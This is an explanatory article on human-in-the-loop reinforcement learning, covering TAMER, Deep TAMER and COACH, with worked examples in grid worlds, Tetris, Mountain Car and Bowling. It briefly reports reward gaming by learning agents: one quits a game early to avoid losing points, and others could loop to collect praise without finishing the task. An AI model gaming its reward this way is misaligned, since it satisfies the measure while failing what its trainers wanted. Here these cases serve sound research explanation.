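# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning in simple control and game environments: where human feedback helps and where it fails

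## What is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, and why is it studied in small environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that grades the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. In most systems a programmer writes the grading rule in advance. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person, the trainer, takes part while the agent is learning, usually by watching it and judging what it does. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) use the term more broadly in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that all reinforcement learning has people in the loop because people design the agent, evaluate it and decide whether to deploy it. That is true, but it makes the term hard to use, and the narrower sense is more common.

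Much of the evidence about such training comes from small environments, such as a robot on a grid of a few dozen squares, a pole on a moving cart, or a game of Tetris. Nobody needs an agent trained for these tasks, but they let researchers check how the trainer's judgements affected the agent, which is hard to do elsewhere.

### One grid in the field's terms

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses a small grid world with 30 squares. A simulated robot can move up, down, left or right, and if it moves into a wall, it stays where it was. It always starts from the same square, and the shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves.

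The square the robot occupies is the state, s, and the move it makes is the action, a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Here it could be a list of 30 arrows, one per square. After each move the agent receives a reward, a single number that depends on the state and the action. A reward that comes from a score built into the environment is called an environment reward. A simple choice for the grid is 0 for the move that reaches the goal and −1 for every other move, so that longer routes earn a lower total reward.

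What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually given less weight. If r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the step after that, and so on, then

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. When γ = 1, all rewards count equally, so under the −1 rule the shortest route earns a total of −18 and a route of 25 moves earns −24.

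Lower values of γ shorten the agent's horizon quickly. Suppose the only reward in the grid is 1 point for entering the goal. The shortest route collects it on the nineteenth move, so its discounted value at the start is γ¹⁸: about 0.83 if γ is 0.99, 0.15 if γ is 0.9, and less than 0.002 if γ is 0.7. With γ = 0, called myopic learning, the agent maximizes only the next reward, so every direction has the same value at the start. It can then learn the route only if individual steps are rewarded, which a trainer can do by approving or disapproving of each move.

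How much a given γ discounts future reward also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone mention an earlier system with a high γ of 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its weight.

Many algorithms work through a value function, Q(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Given good estimates of Q, choosing is easy: in each square, take the action with the highest value. A common way to learn the estimates is to update them one step at a time:

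Q(s, a) ← r + γ · (the highest Q available in the next state)

With γ = 0, the second term vanishes and Q is the immediate reward. The agent then only has to predict that reward, which is a much easier task and an ordinary prediction problem.

In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the attempt, and later rewards don't count towards the moves that led there. In a continuing task, the robot returns to the start and rewards keep adding up across the restart. The same grid can be used for either task, and the two may look the same on screen, because the difference is in how the agent counts rewards.

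When a time limit cuts an attempt short, the update should still include the γ term, because the agent could have continued. The update should drop the term only when the task itself has ended. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the most common collection of test environments, a large amount of tutorial code ignored this difference.

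### When a person supplies the judgement

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition rules and rewards. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) consider a problem with no reward function, where a human trainer watches the agent on a screen. They write this problem as MDP\R, an MDP without its reward.

A programmed reward function immediately returns a number for every state and action, and the number for a given state and action never changes. Human trainers respond late, skip most steps, and may well expect more as the agent improves. Many methods therefore fit a reward model, a function that predicts how the trainer would judge behaviour, and let the agent learn from the predictions. They also have to work out which earlier actions the trainer's feedback refers to, which is called the credit assignment problem.

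There are two good reasons to use human feedback despite the trouble. First, success is often hard to express as a formula, and agents exploit the gaps in a bad one, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One agent they cite learned to quit a game early to avoid losing points. Second, people can judge how well a task is done even when they cannot do it themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who helps athletes without being able to match them.

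Feedback, meaning any judgement the trainer gives, comes in several forms, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort by what the person intends. Some forms evaluate what the agent did:

- With good/bad signals, the trainer presses one of two buttons while the agent acts.
- With ratings, the trainer gives a step, a stretch of behaviour or a whole episode a number on a scale.
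- With comparisons, the trainer looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one.

Other forms instruct the agent, and these require the trainer to know what a better action would be:

- With advice, the trainer names the action to take in a particular state.
- With corrections, the trainer takes something the agent did and shows or describes how to change it.
- With demonstrations, the trainer performs the task while the agent records the states and actions.

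Any of these can be the agent's only guide, or can supplement an environment reward.

When a person judges an agent's behaviour, success can be measured against two objectives, and the distinction between them is central to Knox and Stone's 2014 article. The learning objective is the quantity the algorithm maximises, such as the sum of predicted future feedback. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and people judge the result by it, but the agent has no access to it. For example, a trainer who wants a robot to come to her might reward every move in her direction. An algorithm that maximises total future reward may then keep collecting reward for moves without ever reaching her. Knox and Stone report many agents that did well by the learning objective and badly by the task objective. A designer can change the learning objective, for instance through the discount factor γ, but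 has much less control over how people give feedback.

### The test environments

Six kinds of environment recur in this research. The grid world is the simplest, since a computer can list every state.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, the agent earns +1 for every step, so its score is the number of steps the episode lasts.

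Mountain Car puts an underpowered car in a valley with a flag on the right-hand hill. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and it loses 1 point per step. Under the equations of motion on the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the engine changes the car's speed by at most 0.001 per step, while gravity on the steepest slope changes it by 0.0025. The car therefore can't drive straight up to the flag and has to back up the opposite hill first to gain momentum. An agent that never reaches the flag gets the same score every time, so the score doesn't help it work out what to try next.

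In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece, and the score is the number of lines cleared. The number of possible boards is enormous, so the agent has to generalise from board features.

The Atari game Bowling has an even larger state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which the agent received the two latest screen images, each 160 by 160 pixels. The agent could do nothing, move up, move down or bowl, and it could put spin on the ball once during its roll. The maximum score is 270.

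Simulated robot locomotion differs from the other environments because the actions are continuous forces on the robot's joints. Much of this work runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Zhang and colleagues list among the field's common test domains.

For a human trainer, the endings and the speeds matter as much as the rules:

| Environment | When an episode ends | How fast decisions come |
|---|---|---|
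| Grid world (Knox and Stone) | At the goal | One every 0.8 seconds |
| CartPole | When the pole tilts past 12°, the cart reaches the edge of the track, or 500 steps pass | 50 per simulated second |
| Mountain Car | At the flag, or after 200 steps | About one every 0.15 seconds in the experiments of Knox and Stone |
| Tetris | When the pieces reach the top | Less than one per second |
| Atari Bowling | After the tenth frame | About 20 per second |
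| Simulated locomotion | Usually after 1,000 steps; in some versions also when the body falls | Usually 20 or more per simulated second |

Knox and Stone judged that trainers can label single actions when the actions are several seconds apart, but not when several happen each second. Tetris is slow enough for trainers to judge each placement. Mountain Car is too fast, and Bowling is worse because trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell. Their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin it referred to, and the agent made another 40 to 80 decisions in that time. CartPole at full speed is hard for people to play, let alone judge. Imperial College London's teaching page *Why CartPole?* shows the game in slow motion, at ten frames a second.

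### What small environments offer

In *Cobot*, an early study outside a small environment, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a learning agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it with a typed command, and it also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

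Cobot's average reward fell over those months. In most reinforcement learning that would mean failure, but Isbell and colleagues argued that here it reflected users growing bored with actions they had once liked, and satisfied users no longer giving feedback. Cobot did learn behaviour that matched the preferences of users who had clear ones. Their explanation is plausible, but LambdaMOO had no independent score to test it against, and nobody could rerun the experiment with the same users in the same mood.

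Later researchers mostly chose tasks where they could measure performance. In 2006 Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a simulated kitchen and added the trainer's signals to the environment reward. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009, which learns in real time from a trainer's positive and negative signals alone. Preference learning, which replaces these signals with comparisons, began with two independent papers in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks, and this approach later became a standard way to fine-tune language models. During the 2020s research groups also ran larger user studies with enough trainers to compare people as well as algorithms.

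The main advantage of a small environment is that it has a score researchers can hide from the agent and use to measure how well the training worked. In their 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone explained the environment reward to the trainers and asked them to train for it, hid it from the agent, and then used it to evaluate the result. Cobot's environment had no such score, which made the fall in its average reward much harder to explain.

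Runs are also short. Knox and Stone (2009) told their Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training. A Bowling trainer typically gave on the order of 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, roughly a third of what Cobot collected from everyone in five months. The Bowling agent could learn on an ordinary laptop. Other groups can repeat the work if they use the same task. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) see the lack of standard environments and implementations as a serious obstacle to comparing results. As a remedy, they offer Gymnasium, a software library that includes the current versions of CartPole and Mountain Car.

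Small environments also let researchers isolate the cause of a failure. When an agent trained by a person does badly, the fault may lie in the feedback, in the learning objective, or in an algorithm that has not yet found a policy that maximises that objective. In their 30-square grid, Knox and Stone could nearly rule out the algorithm, because their agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move and so nearly always took the best action under its current reward model. If it still wandered away from the goal, the fault lay in the objective or the feedback.

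That method doesn't work in larger tasks, where no computer can go through all the states between two moves. The hidden score can stand in for the task objective only because the experimenters told the trainers what goal to train for. A person training a household robot has her own goals, and there is no score to check them against.

The tasks are also unusually easy to judge. Trainers can see the whole environment at once, and most mistakes show within seconds. In 2009, Knox and Stone listed hidden behaviour and delayed results as problems still to investigate. Metz and colleagues say that simple feedback can suit closed tasks with a clear outcome, while open-ended tasks call for richer feedback. Success with two-button feedback in Mountain Car is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on tasks where people disagree about what good work looks like.

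Finally, the runs need little computing, but human feedback is still hard to collect. The 2009 experiments had nine trainers for Tetris and nineteen for Mountain Car. Warnell and colleagues had nine for their main Bowling result, and kept to that one game because human data was hard to collect. Many researchers get around the shortage with a simulated trainer, a program that computes its feedback from the environment reward. It can answer thousands of queries overnight, but it doesn't reproduce human boredom, distraction or inconsistency unless researchers program them in.

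## How can an agent learn from a person pressing "good" and "bad"?

In the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments of 2009, each trainer watched the screen and pressed *p* for positive feedback or *n* for negative. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) turned these key presses into a policy. Knox and Stone (2008) first described the method in *TAMER*, for Tetris alone, and a year later they extended it to tasks too fast for a person to judge move by move. Many later researchers build on TAMER or compare their own methods with it.

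### From key presses to a policy

TAMER is built around a reward model, which Knox and Stone write as Ĥ(s, a). It is the agent's estimate of the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. The hat distinguishes it from H, the trainer's actual way of judging, which the agent never sees. At every time step the agent goes through the same short routine:

1. It adds up the key presses since the previous step into one number, h. Pressing *p* twice counts for more than pressing it once.
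2. If h is not zero, it subtracts its prediction from h and shifts the model a little in the direction that makes this error smaller.
3. If h is zero, it leaves the model as it is.
4. It looks at the new state, predicts the signal for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In Tetris, the model was a weighted sum of 22 board features, including the height of each column, the height of the tallest one and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). The agent described each placement by how it would change these numbers. Suppose all the weights start at zero, and the agent drops a piece that creates one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows. The trainer presses *n* once, so h is −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on holes becomes −0.01 and the weight on the tallest column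 becomes −0.02. The model now predicts a worse signal for any placement that makes holes or raises the tallest column, including on boards the trainer has never commented on.

The trainer judges a placement while the next piece is falling, after the agent has already chosen where that piece will go. The agent can therefore repeat a mistake once before the first punishment takes effect.

The agent skips the update in step 3 because silence is ambiguous. Knox and Stone point out that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have quit because the policy is already satisfactory. If the agent counted silence as a signal of 0, its predictions would drift towards 0 whenever the trainer took a break, and it would gradually lose a policy the trainer was happy with.

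### Why this is supervised learning

TAMER learns with γ = 0, so the target of each update is h alone, with no estimate of later rewards. The agent collects examples that each pair a state and an action with a number from the trainer, and it learns to predict that number. This is supervised learning, like predicting the price of a house from its floor area.

The two kinds of learning are so close that Knox and Stone published instructions for turning one into the other. The instructions start from Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q from environment reward. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces the environment reward with the trainer's signal, makes the agent always take the highest-valued action, and skips the update when the signal is 0. The programmer also sets λ, which spreads each reward back over earlier actions, to 0. Finally, Knox and Stone suggest considering a step size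 of 0.01 or less.

Knox and Stone argue that γ can be set to 0 because the trainer looks ahead for the agent. Without a trainer, an agent that seeks only the next reward would have no reason to back away from the flag in Mountain Car. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces but will lead to trouble later. An environment reward for winning would be 0 for this move, as for every other move before the end of the game, but a trainer who sees the trouble coming can punish the move at once. If trainers behave like this, each signal already includes a judgement about the long term, so the agent doesn't need to add up future signals.

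Knox and colleagues presented this as a conjecture and had not tested it. It also requires a trainer who knows which moves are good, and gives that trainer more work. Knox, Stone and Breazeal later acknowledged in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that a myopic agent needs to be told the right behaviour in each situation, such as going left at a certain corner. An agent with a higher discount factor could in principle learn from signals about outcomes, such as reaching the goal.

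On the other hand, the model can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. With a small step size and a quarter of an hour of feedback, its predictions may never get near the trainer's true values. But the agent only compares actions, so what it needs is that

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

If the trainer would give one action +1 and another −1, an agent that predicts 0.05 and −0.02 makes the same choice as it would with the true values.

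### Exploring without random moves

Reinforcement learning agents usually take a random action now and then, because an agent that always picks the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. Knox and Stone's agents took no random actions but still explored, because the trainer's feedback could lower the rating of the highest-rated action.

Suppose the car is at the bottom of the valley and the predicted signals are 0.2 for accelerating right, 0 for left and −0.1 for coasting. The car accelerates right, and the trainer presses *n*. If the step size is 0.1 and the signal affects only this action, the prediction for right drops to 0.2 + 0.1 · (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08. Right still has the highest prediction, so the car accelerates right again. A second press lowers the prediction to −0.028, which is below the prediction for left, so the car tries left.

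So the trainer decides when the agent explores. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for both of their tasks, but they note that it fails if there are actions the trainer hasn't thought of or can't evaluate. A trainer who is content with a mediocre action can also keep the agent from ever trying a better one. Knox and Stone were evidently worried about this, since they warned Mountain Car trainers that one of the biggest dangers to the results was deciding that the agent was "good enough". They also had people drive the car themselves first to learn what a nearly optimal run looks like.

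### Which action was the signal about?

In Mountain Car, where a step lasts about 150 milliseconds, the car has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone handle this with a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. Let f(x) be the probability density for a signal arriving x seconds after the event it refers to. If a step began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the trainer was judging that step:

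credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = e to x = b

The calculation assumes that each signal refers to exactly one step and that the agent doesn't know which, so the credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone give delays below 0.2 seconds a probability of zero, because people cannot respond that fast.

For Mountain Car they used a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The window is 0.4 seconds wide, so the credit for a step is the part of it that lies inside the window, divided by 0.4. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, the four most recent steps come out like this:

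| Step | Seconds before the signal | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | None | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent predicts the signal as the weighted sum 0.25·Ĥ₂ + 0.375·Ĥ₃ + 0.375·Ĥ₄, where Ĥ₂ is the predicted signal for the second step, and so on. It compares this sum with h and distributes the correction in the same proportions, so the most recent step gets none. If the car reversed direction a tenth of a second before the trainer pressed *p*, the agent credits the old direction. This is sensible because the trainer can't yet have reacted to the new one.

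If the trainer was judging only one step, most of the credit from each press goes to the wrong steps. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm because the credit stays among recent events. In Mountain Car, neighbouring steps also tend to involve the same action, and over many presses a consistent trainer's "good" signals will fall on good actions more often than on bad ones. These factors don't help if the assumed delay distribution is badly wrong.

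Training can also fail when the trainer and the agent disagree about what is happening. In 2013 Knox and colleagues used TAMER on a wheeled robot called Nexi, with Knox as the only trainer. The robot took a moment to start moving visibly after each change of action, so feedback could be credited to the wrong action. The team lengthened the robot's turns to 2.5 seconds so that the trainer could see each one clearly. The most common cause of failed sessions was a loss of tracking. The robot was supposed to respond to an object that Knox moved around, and when the object left the cameras' range, the robot kept acting on its last known position. Knox didn't notice and went on judging behaviour that made no sense from where he stood, so the team added an alarm to alert him when the object was out of range.

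### Nine people teach Tetris

Of the nine Tetris trainers, five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told none of them about the board features or the algorithm. Each trainer did two practice runs, and the reported data come from the third run. Before the second practice run, Knox and Stone advised the trainers to break a habit by punishing anything related to it. To bring out a new behaviour, they advised punishing more and praising less until the behaviour appeared, then rewarding it heavily. The AI group could practise for as long as they liked, and competed for Russian vodka or a dinner.

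The agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. Knox and Stone set this against published results for other methods:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
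| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two are policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and keep the changes that lead to better games, without predicting rewards or values. They improve very slowly at first. The genetic algorithm showed no improvement in its first 500 games, but by the end it cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines per game as the human-trained agents.

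The early lead is real, but the table makes it look a little clearer than it was. It counts only the new agent's games and leaves out the practice in which the trainer learned how to train. An earlier version of the relational method also came close, clearing about 42 lines in its third game, but its inventors rejected it because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it had learned. Knox and Stone say that their agent clearly did not unlearn. They base this on training by one of themselves, because most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and the agents' policies hardly changed after that.

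Most trainers said they stopped because they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. Impatience may have played a part, but Knox and Stone suspected the learning algorithm. A model updated in constant-sized steps after every signal may never settle on precise weights, and classical reinforcement learning algorithms with the same kind of update also do badly at Tetris. They also suggest that 22 weights, though enough to describe an excellent policy, may be too few to predict a person's signals. A weighted sum of the same features can clear hundreds of thousands of lines if a search chooses the weights for that purpose, but TAMER has to choose weights that reproduce the trainer's judgements, which may be harder. Nobody separated these explanations experimentally, so the Tetris result doesn't show that 66 lines is the most an agent can learn to clear from human feedback.

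### Nineteen people teach Mountain Car

The Mountain Car experiment allows a fairer comparison, because Knox and Stone ran the competing algorithm, Sarsa(λ), themselves and gave it the same features and type of model. Nineteen people, four of them without a computer science background, each trained three agents for 20 episodes. The first run was practice, and the results combine the second and third. Sarsa(λ) learned from the environment reward. Knox and Stone tuned one version, Sarsa-3, for the best total reward over the first three episodes, and another, Sarsa-20, over the first 20.

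On average, the human-trained agents stayed ahead of Sarsa-3 throughout. They beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes and were about level with it afterward. Over all 20 episodes they collected more total reward than either version, which here means they spent less time getting to the flag. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

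The agents' performance depended on who trained them. Agents trained by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, so the gap between them partly reflects luck and exaggerates the differences in skill. Even so, an average over trainers can hide cases where the algorithm would have done better on its own.

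The graphs don't show the preparation on either side of this comparison. Each trainer had already driven the car and trained one agent. The Sarsa agents had gone through at least fifty rounds of parameter tuning, each of which used episodes. For someone with a new task who doesn't know which parameters work well, TAMER's advantage could be larger than the results suggest, if a practised trainer is available.

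### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum works if someone has already chosen good features, but nobody had done so for raw images. In Bowling, each state consists of two screens, which together contain 51,200 numbers. Deep TAMER, by Warnell and colleagues, still predicts the trainer's signal and takes the action with the highest prediction, but it changes most of the rest of the method.

The biggest change is replacing the weighted sum with a deep neural network. A network that reads images has far too many parameters to train on 15 minutes of key presses, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of it before any person was involved. They let an agent play at random, collected the screens, and used them to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses each state to 100 numbers and the second learns to reconstruct the state from them. They kept the first network and froze its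 76,035 parameters. They used the trainer's feedback to fit only a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output per action, or roughly 2,000 parameters.

Deep TAMER also learns from each signal many times, not just once as TAMER does. It stores every signal in a replay buffer with the steps the signal might refer to. The agent updates its model when a new signal arrives and again every 10 steps with samples from the buffer. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made around four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones.

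A third change is that Deep TAMER compares the signal with each step's prediction separately and multiplies each squared error by that step's credit. TAMER instead compares the signal with the weighted sum of the predictions for all the steps in the window. Suppose two steps share the credit equally, their predictions are 2 and 0, and the trainer gives +1. The weighted sum is 1, so the error is zero and TAMER changes nothing, even though neither prediction matches the signal. Deep TAMER would move both predictions towards 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this better reflects the intuition that a signal applies to individual actions.

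Finally, Warnell and colleagues stretched the delay window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds, to allow for trainers who wait to see the pins fall. At 20 steps per second, this spreads the credit for each signal evenly over 76 steps, or about 1.3% per step. They also tried a gamma distribution, suggested by Knox and Stone, that peaks within the first half second or so. The important throws and spins usually came more than 2 seconds before the feedback, and the gamma distribution puts only about 1% of the credit there, compared with just over half for the uniform window. Agents with the uniform window, trained by nine people, learned better than agents with the gamma distribution, trained by eight.

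In the main experiment, nine people used Deep TAMER and another nine used the original TAMER on the same screens. Each person played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15. The Deep TAMER agents passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine ended up better than their trainers. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method, which had learned from human demonstrations. The original TAMER learned nothing useful, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, in the same 15 minutes. In published results, both algorithms still fail at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps.

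Six agents outplayed their trainers, which is good evidence that people can judge a task better than they can do it. The trainers' scores were not very hard to beat, since each came from just two games, but the tester was an expert.

The comparison with the original TAMER is less informative because Deep TAMER added a pre-trained image encoder, a replay buffer and a new way of computing errors all at once. Warnell and colleagues attribute the original's failure to its linear model, which is plausible, since a weighted sum of pixels is a poor description of a bowling lane. But they didn't test a version with only some of the changes, so their experiment can't show how much the buffer contributed, or whether a linear model using the 100 compressed numbers would have done nearly as well.

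### Deep TAMER as a baseline

Later researchers have mostly used Deep TAMER as a baseline, and it has usually performed worse than their new methods, though often under conditions that did not favour it. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, objected that Deep TAMER cannot use environment reward even when it is available, and combined it with an agent that can. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes DQN-TAMER's gain over Deep TAMER in grid worlds as slight, and cautions that the feedback came from a program that measured the distance to the goal.

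Wrong signals are a more serious problem. In *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), Deep TAMER performed much worse when 30% of the feedback was wrong. A version that tried to detect the errors, using a small set of clean feedback, still learned. This experiment had no human trainers either.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test with real people, using 50 trainers. It compares GUIDE, a method that adds a trainer's feedback to the environment reward, with a strengthened Deep TAMER that could handle continuous actions. The two were about equal on Bowling. On two harder tasks, finding a treasure in a maze and catching a moving opponent, Deep TAMER's success rate was up to 40 percentage points lower, averaged over all 50 trainers. However, GUIDE also learned from the reward for reaching the target, which Deep TAMER ignores by design, so the gap reflects the value of a second source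 of information at least as much as any weakness in how Deep TAMER handles feedback.

In that study, Zhang and colleagues used a modified version of Bowling in which the agent makes one choice per roll, covering where to start, when to steer and in which direction. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no trainer did about as well as the methods that had one. This suggests that Deep TAMER's huge lead in 2017 was partly due to the original frame-by-frame controls, which make it very hard for an algorithm to work out which of its many small actions knocked down the pins. A trainer's signal arrives a few seconds after the throw and narrows that search a great deal, but it helps less when the task leaves little to search through.

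Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a model that adapts step by step. Deep TAMER's buffer has no size limit, so the agent keeps relearning from praise given in the first minute for behaviour that the trainer might punish in the fifteenth. Deep TAMER's first experiment was too short to expose this problem. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined the recorded feedback from the GUIDE study and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. This inconsistency was weakest in Bowling, the only task on which Warnell and colleagues had tested Deep TAMER.

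### A fast start and a low ceiling

Knox and Stone concluded in 2009 that agents trained by people reach a good policy after very few attempts, while well-tuned reinforcement learning reaches higher peak performance after many more. The finding about human-trained agents has held up well in Tetris, the opening episodes of Mountain Car and the original version of Bowling. In Tetris and Mountain Car, it held for trainers who knew nothing about programming.

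The evidence for the low ceiling is weaker and comes mainly from Tetris, where the gap is enormous but its cause is unclear. In Mountain Car, the average human-trained agent performed as well as the better Sarsa agent at the end. In Bowling, the algorithms without a trainer never learned enough to reach a higher peak.

Even so, learning from feedback alone probably limits how well an agent can play. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward, since the agent maximises predicted feedback instead. Once the agent plays so well that the trainer can't tell a good move from a slightly better one, it can't improve further from the feedback. A built-in score still distinguishes 10,000 lines of Tetris from 11,000, but no trainer would watch games that long. Knox and Stone therefore proposed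 relying more on the trainer at the start and on the environment reward, where there is one, for fine-tuning.

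## What does a person's "good" mean to a learning algorithm?

A TAMER agent treats a key press for "good" as a score for what it just did. Other algorithms interpret the same key press differently, so it can strengthen a behaviour under one algorithm and weaken it under another. The trainer usually doesn't know which algorithm the agent is using.

### One key press, four updates

Suppose a robot can move left or right. It moves right, and the trainer presses "good" once, which counts as +1. Researchers have read that signal in four ways:

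- As a reward to be summed. The agent adds the signal to the best total it expects from the next state, as in ordinary Q-learning, and looks for behaviour that collects the most over time.
- As a direct score of the action. The agent moves its prediction for the action towards 1, as TAMER does.
- As an advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it acts as it usually does, so a positive advantage means that the action was better than the agent's current habit. The agent makes the action more likely.
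- As evidence that the action is the right one. The agent counts the signals and works out how probable it is that the trainer wants this action.

With a step size of 0.1, one press could have these effects:

| Reading | What the agent stores for "right" | Before | After one "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Expected total of signals (γ = 0.9, best total in the next state 3) | 2 | 2.17 |
| Score | Predicted signal | 2 | 1.9 |
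| Advantage | Probability of moving right | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Evidence | Probability that right is correct, if 80% of signals are accurate | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The score went down because the trainer used to press twice and this time pressed once.

Treating a person's "good" as a reward has worked in some systems. Cobot did this in LambdaMOO, and another group did it to train the controller of a prosthetic arm. But the trainer then has to avoid giving feedback that lets the agent earn more praise by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing the task. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) also cites behavioural evidence that people don't typically give feedback as a reward for each step.

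### Better than usual

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an action against what the agent normally does. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three actions in an earlier version of the article. Suppose the actions have Q values of 2, 6 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +4. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of −4. The best action's advantage shrinks to 0 as it becomes a habit. So a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, punishes it once the agent usually does better, and stops praising good behaviour that has become routine. Behaviour analysts teach people to train this way deliberately.

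To see whether untrained people do it too, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant set a slider with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. The dog didn't learn from this feedback, and on its third and last walk it always took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. On the first two walks, depending on the participant's group, the dog crossed the green squares, took that same route, or took the best one.

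On the first step of the last walk, people who had watched a bad dog gave median feedback of +24. Those who had watched the mediocre route twice gave −23.5, and those who had watched a good dog gave −18. The step was identical, so people were judging it against what they had seen before. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because everyone had watched two walks. It could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as a session went on.

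The feedback matches the advantage less closely. A dog that repeats its habit has an advantage of about 0 and a dog that gets worse has a negative advantage, so people who saw no change should have been roughly neutral and people who saw a decline should have been the harshest, but the two groups did not differ significantly. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. They also told participants at the start whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which invites a comparison.

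### How COACH works

Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), takes the advantage reading literally. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second function that estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH has no critic because the trainer does that job. It has no reward model either. Each signal f changes the policy's parameters, θ, directly:

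Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest, and α is the step size. The agent collects more signals for the actions it takes more often, and dividing by π(s, a) compensates for that.

The formula rests on the standard result that an agent can increase its return by weighting each action's ∇π by Q(s, a). The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting the same number, such as V(s), from every Q in that state therefore doesn't change the average update. If the trainer's signals average out to the advantage, the agent reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. A trainer would need to know the agent's policy to give exact advantages, but in practice she estimates it by watching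 the agent.

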